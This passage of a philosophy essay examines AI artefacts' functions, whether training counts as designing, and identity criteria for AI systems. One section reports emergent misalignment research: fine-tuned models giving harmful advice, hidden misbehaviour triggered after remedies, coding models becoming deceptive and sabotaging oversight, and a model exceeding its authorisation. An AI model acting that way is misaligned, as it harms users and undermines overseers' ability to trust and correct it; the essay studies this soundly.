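Artiga proposes combining the theories. On his account, an effect is a paradigm case of an artefact's function if people reproduced that type of artefact partly because of the effect, and someone in control designs, makes or uses the artefact to produce that effect. Giving legal answers meets only the condition about intention when the product launches, but meets both conditions once the product has succeeded. Keeping lonely people attached meets only the condition about history, as long as nobody intends it.

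Toyoshima, Barton and Koslicki argue in *Artifactual Functions* that people can mean at least two different kinds of thing by the function of a material artefact. Something similar seems true of AI. A judge deciding whether an AI company owes a customer a refund needs to know what the company told customers the model was for, while a researcher trying to predict how the next version will behave needs to know what training and the market have favoured.

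### Tests without an explanation

Condition C requires the company to justify its belief that the model can answer legal questions. An engineer can use physics to justify the same sort of belief about a kettle, because a current passing through a resistance produces heat. Nobody can justify the belief this way for a large language model, whose answers depend on billions of weights. If C required an explanation of how the structure produces the capacity, nobody could justifiably ascribe any function to such a model, even after it had worked well for years.

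As Houkes and Vermaas state it, C requires grounds for believing *that* the object has the capacity, but these need not be knowledge of *how* it works. A company has such grounds if it puts 5,000 legal questions to its model and independent lawyers find almost all the answers correct. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) defends a related view of algorithms in general, that people can justify their trust in an algorithm by its reliability, without needing to see inside it.

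Aspirin is a good precedent for attributing a function to something before knowing how it works. Bayer began selling it in 1899, but John Vane did not show until 1971 that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain and inflammation. Doctors were clearly justified in calling it a painkiller in the meantime, because they had watched it relieve pain and something in the tablet had to be responsible. In the same way, good test results are indirect evidence that something in a model's weights supports the capacity being tested, which partly meets the demand that function be tied to structure.

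Understanding a mechanism is no substitute for testing, either, as doctors learned from the drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats.

Tests support a weaker conclusion about a language model than about a drug. Aspirin has a fixed chemical composition, so the tablet a patient swallows is much the same as the tablets in the trials, and human bodies are alike in most relevant ways. The requests people type into a language model vary without limit. Some test questions may also have appeared in the training text, so the model may be repeating answers it has in effect memorised, and an answer about the law that was correct during testing may be wrong now because the law has changed. Trials and long use can miss problems even with a drug. In the early 1980s, after aspirin had been in use for eighty years, American health authorities warned parents not to give it to children with flu or chickenpox,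 because researchers had linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness.

A company can therefore meet condition C by testing alone, but only for capacities its tests cover. If it tested the model on English tenancy law, those tests give it no grounds for selling the model as an adviser on Brazilian tax.

The demand for justification has an odd consequence when a product doesn't work at all. Suppose a company sells software for detecting lies from people's faces, knowing that it does no better than a coin toss. The company can't justifiably ascribe the function of detecting lies to it. The software has no such function on the etiological theory either, because no earlier version detected lies. Yet a customer who wants her money back will say that the software doesn't do what it is for. Artiga discusses similar cases, which Preston calls phantom functions. His examples include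 amulets against the evil eye and electric bug zappers, which may increase the number of mosquitoes nearby. ICE can handle the customer's complaint better than it first appears, because it makes justification relative to a person and her evidence. If she had good reason to trust the company's brochure, she could justifiably ascribe that function to the software, even though the company could not.

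### Inside the network

A kettle's parts also have functions. Engineers chose the element to heat the water and the switch to turn the element off. A neural network has parts too, such as single units and groups of units that become active together, but no engineer chose what each should do. Clint Hurshman (2024), in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?*, argues that the parts of opaque networks have no functions derived from people's intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the parts work. Condition I of ICE supports the same conclusion, because it requires someone to believe that a part has a certain capacity. Developers who don't know what a group of units does have no such belief, and testing the whole model won't give them one.

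This matters to interpretability researchers, who study the insides of trained models. They may want to say, for example, that a group of units represents deadlines in a contract. On many theories of representation, the group represents deadlines only if it has the function of carrying information about them. Without that function, the group could not misrepresent a deadline either, because there would be nothing it was supposed to get right.

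*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* answers Hurshman with what it calls deployment functions. A system has the deployment function of doing G if people design, deploy or use it to do G. A part of the system has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to G by doing F. People's intentions therefore determine the system's function, and how the system works determines the functions of its parts, whether or not anyone knows about them. Because the whole system is supposed to do something, a part that fails to make its characteristic contribution has malfunctioned. The paper presents this as an advantage over a purely causal-role theory, on which such a part would merely be playing a different role.

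The paper supports its account with the example of ancient Roman marine concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because it contains minerals that form plate-like structures and resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but they wanted concrete that would withstand the sea. The minerals contributed to that by forming the plates, so on the paper's account, forming the plates was their function. The minerals also grew through reactions between water and rock, without a builder placing each one, which makes the comparison with a trained network closer.

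The example answers Hurshman well, because it shows that people can give a material a purpose without knowing which of its parts serve that purpose. If the minerals had failed to form in one harbour wall and the wall had crumbled, we would naturally say that something in the concrete had gone wrong.

Hurshman could reply that history explains this equally well. Roman builders presumably reused recipes whose walls had lasted, and this recipe's walls lasted partly because of the minerals. On the etiological theory, that gives the minerals the same function, whatever the builders wanted. The two explanations lead to different conclusions only about the first wall built with the mixture, because its builders wanted it to last but had no successful wall to copy. Anyone who thinks the minerals had a function in that first wall has to appeal to intentions, and accepts the demand about new artefacts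 that Preston would drop.

Hurshman can still draw a more modest conclusion from I and C, that nobody can justifiably ascribe a function to a part that nobody has examined, just as no Roman could have ascribed one to the minerals. But this is a limit on what people know about the parts, and does not show that the parts have no functions.

The conference paper also recommends replacing etiological functions with deployment functions in theories of what AI systems represent, on the grounds that interpretability researchers mostly want to predict failures and improve a model's performance in its current uses, which may differ from what training favoured. This recommendation is harder to accept. In the complaints system that learned to close difficult cases on Friday afternoons, for example, researchers might find a group of units that becomes active only at that time. These units contribute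 nothing to resolving complaints, which is what the company wants from the system, so they have no deployment function and, on this account, would not represent the time of the week. Yet a researcher trying to explain the failure would want to say that they do. An etiological theorist can say so, because training kept the units for tracking the time.

Deployment functions also change whenever the use changes. Units that respond to a writer's mood may contribute nothing to a legal answer but a lot to a conversation with Ines. On the deployment account, they could begin to represent sadness because she opened the program for company, even though none of the model's weights had changed. It is easy to accept that an object's function depends on its use, but much odder to say that what a part represents does too.

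Hurshman is therefore wrong to deny functions to the parts of an opaque network just because engineers know nothing about them. But to understand a system that has learned something nobody wanted, researchers need the functions that come from training as well as those that come from deployment.

### Models with no settled use

The legal assistant has a fairly definite purpose because a company sells it for one kind of task. Many well-known chatbots have no such limit. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues (2024), in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, describe language models as multifunctional artefacts that can answer questions, translate, summarise, and write stories and computer code, among other things. They point out that personal computers and smartphones are multifunctional too, but largely because their hardware can run many applications. A language model is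 a single application that does all these things.

ICE allows an artefact to have more than one function. Houkes and Vermaas give the example of aspirin, which people take in an occasional high dose to relieve pain and in a low daily dose to prevent blood clots. These are two use plans with different goals, so the same tablet is a painkiller in one plan and a blood thinner in the other.

Most of a phone's functions come in separate packages of this kind. Somebody designed the alarm clock and showed users how to set it, and somebody else did the same for the map. Each has its own use plan and therefore its own standard for working properly, so an alarm that doesn't ring has malfunctioned. Even so, Houkes and Vermaas thought in 2009 that phones with more and more features might belong to many definite use plans, or clearly to none.

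General-purpose models fit that description much better than phones do. The plan that comes with such a model is little more than typing a request and reading the reply. Users work out the rest, often for a single occasion and without telling anyone, so condition E fails for much of what they do.

If the model's function is simply to do what users ask, it can be unclear what counts as performing that function correctly. A personal computer has an equally general function, which is to run programs, but a programming language specifies quite precisely what counts as running a program correctly. There is no comparable rule for carrying out a request to cheer somebody up. It is also unclear whether a chatbot that plays chess badly has malfunctioned, or whether chess is just something it can't do, as a kettle can't toast bread.

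On the etiological theory, whether a language model that plays chess badly has a chess function depends on whether training or the market favoured good chess. If the developers trained the model on chess problems and kept what improved its play, it has a chess function and performs it badly. If its ability to play is only a by-product of predicting text, it has no such function. The theory is clear, but customers can seldom apply it because companies publish few details of how they train their models.

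A defender of the ordinary-technology view could fairly say that all this is a matter of degree. Penknives, spreadsheets and phones lie between the alarm clock and the general-purpose model, with increasingly open-ended uses. Much of the vagueness also disappears when a company builds a model into a particular product. An electric motor could drive almost anything, but once someone builds it into a washing machine its job is definite. The same is true of a model inside a legal assistant. (The difference also affects identity, because on one account that *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes, only artefacts with the same designed function are candidates for being the same.)

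The lack of a settled plan still has practical consequences. When a kettle fails, its manufacturer can't claim that it was never for boiling water. But a company can advertise a general-purpose model for almost everything. When a customer acts on a bad answer about medicine, the company can then point to its terms of service, where it told people not to rely on the model for medical advice.

But on either theory, the company's terms of service alone don't determine a chatbot's function. On ICE, proper use depends on which plans society recognises, and a company can communicate a plan through its advertisements and product design as well as its terms. On the etiological theory, function depends on why the company trained the model as it did and keeps it running. If millions of people ask a chatbot about their symptoms, and the company trains it to answer them well and uses those answers to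 promote it, then giving medical information is one of its functions, even if the terms of service say otherwise.

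## Whether training counts as designing

If an artefact's function comes from plans that a designer passes on to users, the artefact must have a designer. For a chatbot, the obvious candidates are the people who trained it. They would count as designers under the analysis in *Developing plans of use*, a paper on engineering method, which treats designing as developing plans for using an object. A company can develop such plans for a model without understanding its weights. But engineers usually expect more of a designer. For example, someone who found a working machine and wrote an excellent manual for it would not have designed the machine.

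Whether training counts as designing affects the case that AI is an ordinary technology, because Johnson and Verdicchio rely on designers to keep a machine's unexpected behaviour within limits.

### What a design contains

Kroes (1998), in *Technological Explanations*, describes a design as a complete description of an object, detailed enough to build it from, together with an explanation of how the object will perform its function. Designers usually start with a black box. They know what the object should do, such as tighten and loosen screws, and must show what kind of object would do it.

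Kroes's main example is the Newcomen steam engine, which pumped water out of mines from about 1712. Steam from a boiler fills a cylinder, and a piston inside it rises. The operator closes the steam valve and sprays cold water into the cylinder, which condenses the steam and leaves a partial vacuum. Atmospheric pressure then pushes the piston down, and a beam connected to the piston lifts the pump rods. Engineers in the early eighteenth century could explain all of this. An explanation can contain mistakes and still support a design. One of these engineers, Triewald, wrongly thought that steam was just moist air, but his mistake made no difference to the engine because he was right that steam takes up a lot of room when hot and shrinks when it cools.

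The architecture and weights of a trained model describe it so precisely that anyone who has them can make an exact copy, which no blueprint allows for a kettle. Yet this description does not explain why the model can do what it does. An engineer could work out from drawings of Newcomen's engine that the pump rods would move, but nobody can work out from a list of weights that a model will give sound legal advice.

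Developers do make many of the decisions that lead to the model. They choose the data and the architecture, and Buijsman's *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* also lists the procedure for adjusting the weights, the settings of that procedure and, for a neural network, the starting weights. A different choice for any of these could have produced a different model. The choices sometimes explain a model's behaviour too. Facial recognition systems used to be much less accurate for people with darker skin, and researchers traced the problem to training data that consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces. More varied data reduced the gap. This explanation connects the data to the behaviour without describing the weights.

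Developers can also explain why training works in general: a model that does well on many varied examples tends to do well on similar new ones. So it is fair to say that they design the training process, as an engineer designs a loom. Designing a loom does not amount to designing the cloth, but developers do more than the loom's engineer, because they also choose what the model has to score well on.

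### What one adjustment settles

A single adjustment shows how little of the result anyone has to choose. Suppose a shop has a toy program that sets how formal its replies to customers should be, with one formula for emails and another for text messages:

email formality = *a* × *s*

text formality = *t* × *s*

The weight *s* appears in both formulas. At the start, *a* = 3, *t* = 2 and *s* = 1, so emails score 3 and texts score 2. The shop's owner finds the emails stiff and wants them to score 1. They miss by 2, and the squared miss is 4. Its slope is 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 as *s* changes and 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 as *a* changes. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusted the estate agent's weight, moves each weight against its slope, here by 0.05 times the slope:

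new *s* = 1 − 0.05 × 12 = 0.4

new *a* = 3 − 0.05 × 4 = 2.8

Emails now score 2.8 × 0.4 = 1.12, which is close to what the owner wanted. The weight *t* has not changed, because it is not used to score emails. But the score for texts has fallen from 2 to 0.8. Nobody wanted that score to change, and the training included no text messages.

The owner chose the target, and an engineer chose the formulas, the starting weights and the size of the step. Neither chose 0.8 for texts. Setting *a* to 1 and keeping *s* at 1 would also have hit the target exactly, and would have left the texts alone. Kroes points out that different designs can usually meet the same requirements, so a human designer has to pick one. The designer can consider the texts when choosing, whereas gradient descent goes to whatever solution lies downhill from the starting point.

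In this example, the engineer could have predicted the problem from the formulas and prevented it by giving emails and texts separate weights. In a model with billions of weights, nobody can tell in advance which behaviours depend on the same weights.

### The maker's idea of the thing

Amie Thomasson requires less of makers than Kroes requires of designers. In *Realism and Human Kinds* (2003), she holds that an object is a cup only if it results from a largely successful intention to make a cup. The maker must have a substantive idea of what a cup is, one that largely matches the idea of some earlier cup-makers if there were any, and must try to give the object the features that matter for being a cup. A potter whose clay flies off the wheel hasn't made a cup, but one who ends up with a roughly cup-shaped thing that leaks may have made a bad cup.

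The features that matter can be functional as well as structural. A developer's idea of a chatbot is almost entirely functional: a program that holds a conversation, answers questions and won't help with crimes. Developers know what would count as success and largely achieve it, so they make chatbots by Thomasson's condition, even if they can't say what any particular weight does. It doesn't matter that a program adjusted the weights for them, since Thomasson counts people who design manufacturing machinery as makers, and even customers who order goods to a very specific description. She also allows the idea to take shape while the maker is still experimenting. This fits the history of chatbots, because developers had trained models to predict text before they had a clear idea of the products they would build from them.

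Thomasson contrasts artefacts with things that people produce without meaning to, such as a path worn across a field by many people taking the shortest way. The text in a model's training data resembles the path, since millions of people wrote it for their own reasons and hardly any meant to produce a language model. But the developers who collected the text did mean to produce one.

On Thomasson's account, makers cannot be completely wrong about what it takes to be a thing of the kind they make, because their own idea of that kind helps to determine it. They can still be ignorant of what the thing does. Someone may know what a printing press is and have no idea how it will affect religion in Europe, and a developer can know what a chatbot is supposed to be without knowing that this particular chatbot flatters its users. Thomasson's condition gives good grounds for calling developers the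 makers of their models, but it does little to show how well they know what they have made.

In *The threat of thinking things into existence* (2020), the philosopher Kathrin Koslicki objects that creative intentions are not nearly as powerful or discriminating as accounts like Thomasson's require. She is writing about artefacts in general, but training gives her objection some extra force, because the shop owner's intention was about emails and the training changed the texts as well.

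### An antenna, a circuit and some foxes

Engineers used automatic procedures to find designs long before chatbots. In March 2006 NASA's Space Technology 5 mission launched three small satellites that carried an antenna shaped like a bent paper clip. Engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center had specified what the antenna had to do, including the frequencies and directions it had to cover. A program then generated many wire shapes, simulated their performance, kept the best, and altered and combined them to produce the next generation. When the planned orbit changed, the engineers changed the requirements and ran the program again.

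As in training, people chose the measure of success and a procedure found the structure. But engineers could then calculate from the antenna's bends how it would send and receive signals, using the same physics as for any other antenna. The simulator had already done this for every candidate. The antenna therefore had both the description and the explanation that Kroes requires, although no person had thought of its shape. So a result can be designed even if a machine did the searching.

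Adrian Thompson's circuit is a closer precedent. In 1996 Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used a similar evolutionary method to configure a hundred cells of a reprogrammable chip to distinguish a tone of 1 kilohertz from one of 10 kilohertz. He tested every candidate on the chip itself instead of in a simulation. After several thousand generations the circuit did the job almost perfectly, without the clock that an engineer would normally include to time the signal. Thompson could trace the connections but couldn't fully explain why the circuit worked. It performed worse when he disabled certain cells, even though they had no connection that could affect the output. It also performed worse when he moved it to another part of the same chip, so it seems to have relied on physical quirks of the silicon.

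Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes three things people may not know about a computational system: which algorithm it follows, how its code carries out that algorithm, and what happened when a particular machine ran the code on particular data. Thompson's circuit was especially hard to understand at the level of the particular machine. A large language model is hard to understand mainly at the level of the algorithm. Its developers know the algorithm by which it learned but not the algorithm it learned, and they would face the same difficulty whichever chips they ran it on.

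This kind of opacity also occurs outside machine learning. Creel discusses climate models, which scientists assemble from smaller models of clouds, oceans, ice and so on. Programmers add patches with no basis in theory to make the parts work together, and eventually nobody fully understands the whole, even though people wrote all of it.

However, Thompson's circuit had only one job, which limited how much people could miss by not understanding how it worked. Nobody had to predict, for example, what it would say to a lonely customer.

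Animals can do far more than a circuit, and people have bred them for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began an experiment with silver foxes in which he bred only from the tamest animals of each generation. His team eventually had foxes that wagged their tails and sought out human company. Some of them also had floppy ears, curly tails and patchy coats, which nobody had selected for. Belyaev, like a developer, chose by behaviour and left the mechanism to look after itself, and a narrow choice seemed to bring unrelated traits with it. (In 2019 Kathryn Lord and colleagues questioned this interpretation. The first foxes came from stock that Canadian fur farms had bred, and some of the traits had already appeared there.)

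In some ways developers have more control than breeders. Developers can calculate which way to move each weight, save a copy at every stage and go back to it, or repeat the whole process with different data, while breeders have to work with whatever variation turns up. But breeders, as with the sheepdog, start with an animal that already has most of its abilities.

These precedents count against the idea that AI is new because its makers can't explain why it works, since the same was true of Thompson's circuit and of every farm animal. They are still consistent with a narrower claim, that large language models are new because they are opaque, very general and built by people. Thompson's circuit was opaque but could do only one thing, and farm animals could do many things but nobody had built them from scratch.

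### Behaviour that nobody specified

The best-known evidence that developers can get behaviour they did not ask for comes from experiments on *emergent misalignment*. Jan Betley and colleagues first described it in 2025, and *Nature* published a later version of their paper in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the existing model further on a small, specialised set of 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asked for help with a programming task and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw.

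The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, which its training rewarded, in more than 80 per cent of cases, according to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, a Spanish press report. When the researchers asked it questions unrelated to programming, it gave harmful answers about 20 per cent of the time, whereas the original GPT-4o never did. For example, when a user mentioned being bored, it suggested looking in the medicine cabinet for expired drugs to take. El País's *Una IA entrenada para el mal sugiere matar maridos* (2026) puts the rate of harmful answers at 50 per cent for GPT-4.1, a newer model.

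Two controls help explain this effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on secure code did not produce it, so fine-tuning on code is not enough. The effect also did not appear when the examples presented the insecure code as educational. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) emphasises that the code in this control was nearly identical and that only the implied intention had changed. The model therefore seems to have learned less from the flaws than from the assistant slipping them to someone who hadn't asked for them.

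*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) says the researchers found this result by accident, but it also asks whether the effect would be so surprising in light of the original model's internal representations.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and found it in subjects far from programming. They trained copies of GPT-4o on bad answers to 6,000 questions in each of several subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Models trained on good answers to the same questions did not show the effect. Subtly bad advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly bad advice.

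Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that most studies use a small set of questions and another AI model to judge the answers. The percentages can change with the questions, the judge, or the score at which an answer counts as misaligned, so they don't show that a fine-tuned GPT-4o gives harmful answers to a fifth of everything people ask it.

Domingues and colleagues built a larger test, with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, and used it on eight models, each fine-tuned on thirteen harmful datasets. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no increase in bad behaviour, so the effect appears real, even if its size depends a lot on how researchers measure it. Two models with the same overall rate of bad behaviour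 could still behave badly in quite different ways.

Several studies trace the effect to characters that the model had already learned to imitate. Wang and colleagues broke a model's internal activity down into 2.1 million components and looked for those that fine-tuning had strengthened. They found ten that strongly affected misalignment, the most important of which they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model give harmful answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models made such answers rarer. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar components in four other models. They searched a million web documents for text related to these components and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

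Two further findings suggest that fine-tuning brings out something already in the model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how well it would answer particular questions afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that harmful answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero when researchers removed a group of patterns from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning. Adding the same patterns to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced harmful answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. If the persona explanation is right, the villain was there before fine-tuning, much as Belyaev's foxes may have inherited their patchy coats from the fur farms.

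The explanation is not yet settled. Domingues and colleagues describe rival accounts in which the cause is the intention implied by the training data or some property of the training process. They think nobody can yet test these accounts against one another, because each rests on different models, data and code.

The researchers trained their models on material that was harmful in one narrow respect, and the models became harmful in many others. A defender of AI might object that harmful material predictably produces harmful models, but that doesn't explain why the harm spread. It is also hard to think of an instruction that would have prevented this, in the way that "avoid obstacles" would have helped Johnson and Verdicchio's robot dog.

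The objection is stronger when applied to ordinary products. When Wang and colleagues trained models on text that people had written naturally, broad misalignment appeared only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the trained model had become slightly incoherent. Models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, although they did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. So the experiments are strong evidence that training can produce behaviour nobody specified, but weaker evidence about how often this happens in commercial products.

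### How much control the makers keep

The same research shows that developers can often correct such behaviour once they have found it. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on harmless examples. After 200 examples, they could no longer detect the misalignment. Some repairs worked even with examples unrelated to ethics or safety. The toxic persona pattern also sometimes grew stronger before the model's answers showed that anything was wrong, so it could serve as an early warning.

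This makes training look more like ordinary design. Kroes notes that engineers usually revise the requirements and the structure together as they discover what is possible, rather than going straight from a function to a finished structure. Developers do something similar when they train a model, test it, find a fault and train it again, and the version they release reflects far more of their decisions than the first version did. Interpretability research also supplies a little of the explanation that Kroes requires, but identifying the patterns that make a model act like a villain is still far from explaining why it usually gives good legal advice.

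The repairs may also be incomplete. Wang and colleagues measured misalignment with 44 prompts, so a model that passed could still misbehave on others. Domingues and colleagues report that existing remedies reduce the problem but do not eliminate it, and that some only hide it, so the model passes the standard tests but misbehaves when a prompt contains a certain trigger. Intervening inside a model can also have unpredictable effects. Removing the persona patterns from the model's activity during fine-tuning prevented the harm, but removing them from the adjustments to the weights made no difference. In Infobae's *Una IA desarrolla malas conductas* (2026), Betley acknowledges that there is still no mature science for predicting when and why misalignment arises.

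A company that can't repair a model can still decline to release it. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Shelving it is how a responsible manufacturer treats a faulty product, and the decision supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that companies have good reasons to keep AI under control.

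But controlling a product's release is different from controlling its design. A drug company that abandons a drug after bad trial results protects patients from a side effect that it did not choose and may not understand. Aircraft makers also test their products, but largely to confirm their calculations, whereas AI developers rely on tests to find out what they have made. Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026) quotes an announcement from earlier the same month in which OpenAI itself said that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer.

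### Inscrutability as an excuse

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that no computer system is wholly inscrutable, because somebody always decided that it was fit for a certain use and had reasons for thinking so. Other people can examine those reasons, along with the system's goals, its inputs and outputs, and its effects. In his view, then, developers can fairly be blamed when something goes wrong, even if they can't explain or predict what their models do. He thinks that people who call a system inscrutable are talking about the machine when they should be talking about its builders and the power those builders have over everyone it affects.

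Kroll gives the example of a lender whose model learns that well-dressed people tend to repay their loans. People can see what is wrong with the model without understanding its weights, because good clothes don't make people creditworthy and applicants could fool it by borrowing a suit. A proper check before release would have caught the problem. Kroll calls it malpractice to apply a learning program to the lender's records without asking what the results should capture, and a lender that did so could not blame the complexity of the software.

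He also objects to treating the harm as an unforeseeable side effect, like pollution, because this excuses a system's failures before they happen. Doctors can't foresee every outcome either, but we still expect them to meet a standard of care.

Kroll's argument about responsibility is convincing, and more so as systems become harder to predict. A company that knows its product may behave in ways nobody specified has more reason to test it widely, release it gradually and watch what happens. If it chooses to sell the product anyway, it can't reasonably use its own ignorance as a defence, or excuse itself by describing its models as "grown".

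His claim that inscrutability is always a choice is less convincing. It works for the lender, who could have used a short list of rules instead. But nobody knows how to write a readable set of rules for conversation about anything, so a company that wants to sell a general-purpose chatbot can currently sell only an opaque one. The company is still answerable for choosing to sell it.

Kroll's broad sense of "understanding" also covers less than he suggests. Anyone who had examined the goals, data and test results of Betley's experiment before the model was asked unrelated questions would have found that it wrote insecure code, as its makers intended. They would have understood what the system was for and had good evidence that it worked, but no idea how it might respond to unrelated prompts, such as a user saying they were bored.

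## When two AI systems are the same artefact

A company's test results support its claims about a product only if the product on sale is the one it tested. This is rarely in doubt for a kettle, but AI companies retrain their models, change their instructions and run thousands of copies at once, so somebody has to decide whether the old tests still apply. That decision requires an identity criterion, a rule for when two things of a kind are the same thing, either at one moment or over time. Sets have a simple criterion, which is that two sets are the same if they have the same members. Philosophers have long doubted that artefacts have a comparable one.

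### Ships, bicycles and clocks

According to Plutarch, the Athenians preserved the ship of Theseus by replacing its planks as they rotted, and philosophers disagreed about whether it was still the same ship. Thomas Hobbes made the puzzle harder in 1655 by imagining that someone had kept the old planks and put them back together. There would then be two ships, one with the unbroken history and the other with the original parts.

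In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, until then the default model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5, but gave paying customers the old model back after complaints. There were then two candidates for being the same chatbot as before, the updated ChatGPT with its unbroken history and the restored model with its original weights.

The strictest criterion for artefacts, which philosophers call mereological essentialism, says that two artefacts are the same if and only if they have the same parts. This criterion is clear, but it implies that a cyclist who replaces a tyre has a different bicycle. For a model, the answer depends on what counts as a part. If the parts are chips, moving a model to another data centre produces a new one, even though it answers just as before. If the parts are weights, a computer can compare two models number by number, but each of the thousands of adjustments made during training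 produces a new model.

The philosopher David Wiggins thought that artefacts generally lack the principle of activity that a good criterion of identity needs. *Antirealism and Artefact Kinds* explains this principle as the typical way in which things of a natural kind, such as cats, behave, interact with their surroundings and change. A cat's life processes settle when it begins and ceases to exist, but a bicycle has no such process and can survive the replacement of most of its parts, or even a week in pieces before being reassembled.

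Wiggins did not think that function could define a kind of artefact. All clocks tell the time, but pendulum and quartz clocks do so by quite different mechanisms. He therefore concluded that kinds of artefact are matters of convention. Yet he let function help to define a heart, provided that the heart was also an organ of some definite physiological kind. This suggests defining clocks in a similar way, by combining their function with something about how they work.

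### Function and how the artefact works

Carrara and Vermaas (2009), in *The fine-grained metaphysics of artifactual and biological functional kinds*, call such a combination "function+". The plus sign can stand for various things, but the option they describe in most detail adds two ideas from engineering. An artefact's *operational principle* is how its characteristic parts work together to achieve its purpose. An aeroplane's wing, for example, generates lift because of its shape and its angle to the air. A *normal configuration* is the general shape and arrangement that engineers agree best puts the principle into practice. A car's normal configuration, for example, includes four wheels and a liquid-cooled engine at the front. Carrara and Vermaas call two artefacts technologically identical if they share both an operational principle and a normal configuration.

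The philosopher Andrea Ferrario illustrates the theory in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* with an aeroplane and a rocket. People make both to fly, so both belong to the broad kind of flying artefacts. But an aeroplane's wings get lift from the surrounding air, while a rocket pushes itself by throwing out exhaust. Their operational principles differ, so they cannot be the same artefact. Two aeroplanes with different numbers of seats can be technologically identical, although they fail the same-parts rule.

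Carrara and Vermaas mainly wanted to show that including function among the criteria for sorting artefacts into kinds makes the kinds surprisingly narrow. They describe two identical lengths of metal pipe in a chemical plant, where one carries fluid and the other helps hold the plant together. On some theories of function, the pipes have different functions and so belong to different kinds, although an engineer would find no difference between them. By the same reasoning, a company that puts one model into both a customer-service chatbot and a programming assistant has made two kinds of artefact with identical weights.

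### Ferrario's criteria for AI systems

Only the first part of the theory fits easily when Ferrario applies it to AI. An AI system has what he calls a techno-function, such as predicting a credit score from a person's financial records. A more detailed description of that function picks out a narrower kind of AI system.

He finds no operational principle that all AI systems with the same techno-function share, because what counts as working properly depends on where people use them. Doctors in intensive care may need an explanation of each prediction, but hardly anyone needs one from a spam filter. What people expect of a system can also change during its life.

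This argument conflates how a system works with what people require of it. Two countries may have different rules for spam filters that work in exactly the same way. Developers know how a large trained model learned, but they can't explain how its weights work together to produce good answers. That is a better reason to doubt that anyone can state the model's operational principle.

Ferrario also finds no normal configuration for most AI systems. Electric kettles have one, but many spam filters, chatbots and sepsis predictors follow no patent or industry standard, and services such as Google's AutoML help companies build their own variants. He is less convincing about chatbots, because nearly all large language models share the same basic architecture, the transformer. But an engineer who knows that a model is a transformer can predict much less about what it can do than one who knows that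 a machine has four wheels and an engine.

Ferrario replaces both missing elements with trustworthiness. The people responsible for a system commit themselves to certain standards, such as keeping its accuracy above 90 per cent, keeping false alarms at or below 7.5 per cent for every demographic group, or keeping the system available 99.9 per cent of the time. The full set of commitments is the system's *trustworthiness profile*. Its *trustworthiness level* is a number that summarises how well it is meeting them at a given time. He then states two criteria:

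- At a time: two systems are the same ⇔ they have the same techno-function, the same profile and, at that time, the same level.
- Over time: a system at *t*₁ is the same as it is at *t*₂ ⇔ it has the same techno-function, profile and level at both times.

Neither criterion involves weights, chips or the manufacturer. A company can therefore replace the whole model inside a system and still have the same system, as long as the new model does the same job to the same standard. That is an advantage over the same-parts rule, because AI systems are routinely retrained. Ferrario's definition applies only to systems that went into use at the same time, which is an odd restriction. It means the criteria do not cover an exact copy that a second hospital installs a day later.

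### Losing accuracy and getting it back

Ferrario gives a toy example of a system with a single commitment, to keep its accuracy above 90 per cent. Its level depends on its accuracy as follows:

level = 1 if accuracy is at least 0.9

level = 0.5 if accuracy is at least 0.7 but below 0.9

level = 0 if accuracy is below 0.7

Suppose a hospital uses such a system to find small fractures in X-rays. In January its accuracy is 0.93. By June it has fallen to 0.88 because the hospital bought a new scanner whose images look slightly different. In July the manufacturer retrains the system on the new images, and its accuracy returns to 0.93.

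| Month | Accuracy | Level | Same system as in January, by the formula? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.93 | 1 | Yes |
| June | 0.88 | 0.5 | No |
| July, after retraining | 0.93 | 1 | Yes |

The formula implies that January's system does not exist in June but exists again in July. Ferrario says AI systems do not stop existing and then exist again like this, and he gives two reasons. One is that people can define the level so that small variations, such as the fall from 0.93 to 0.91 in the toy example, make no difference.

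But wherever the steps are, a system's accuracy can be close to the edge of one. If an edge is at 0.9, a fall from 0.901 to 0.899 gives the hospital only 20 more wrong answers in every 10,000 X-rays, yet the system ceases to exist. A fall from 0.88 to 0.71 stays within one step, so the system remains the same even though the hospital gets 1,700 more wrong answers.

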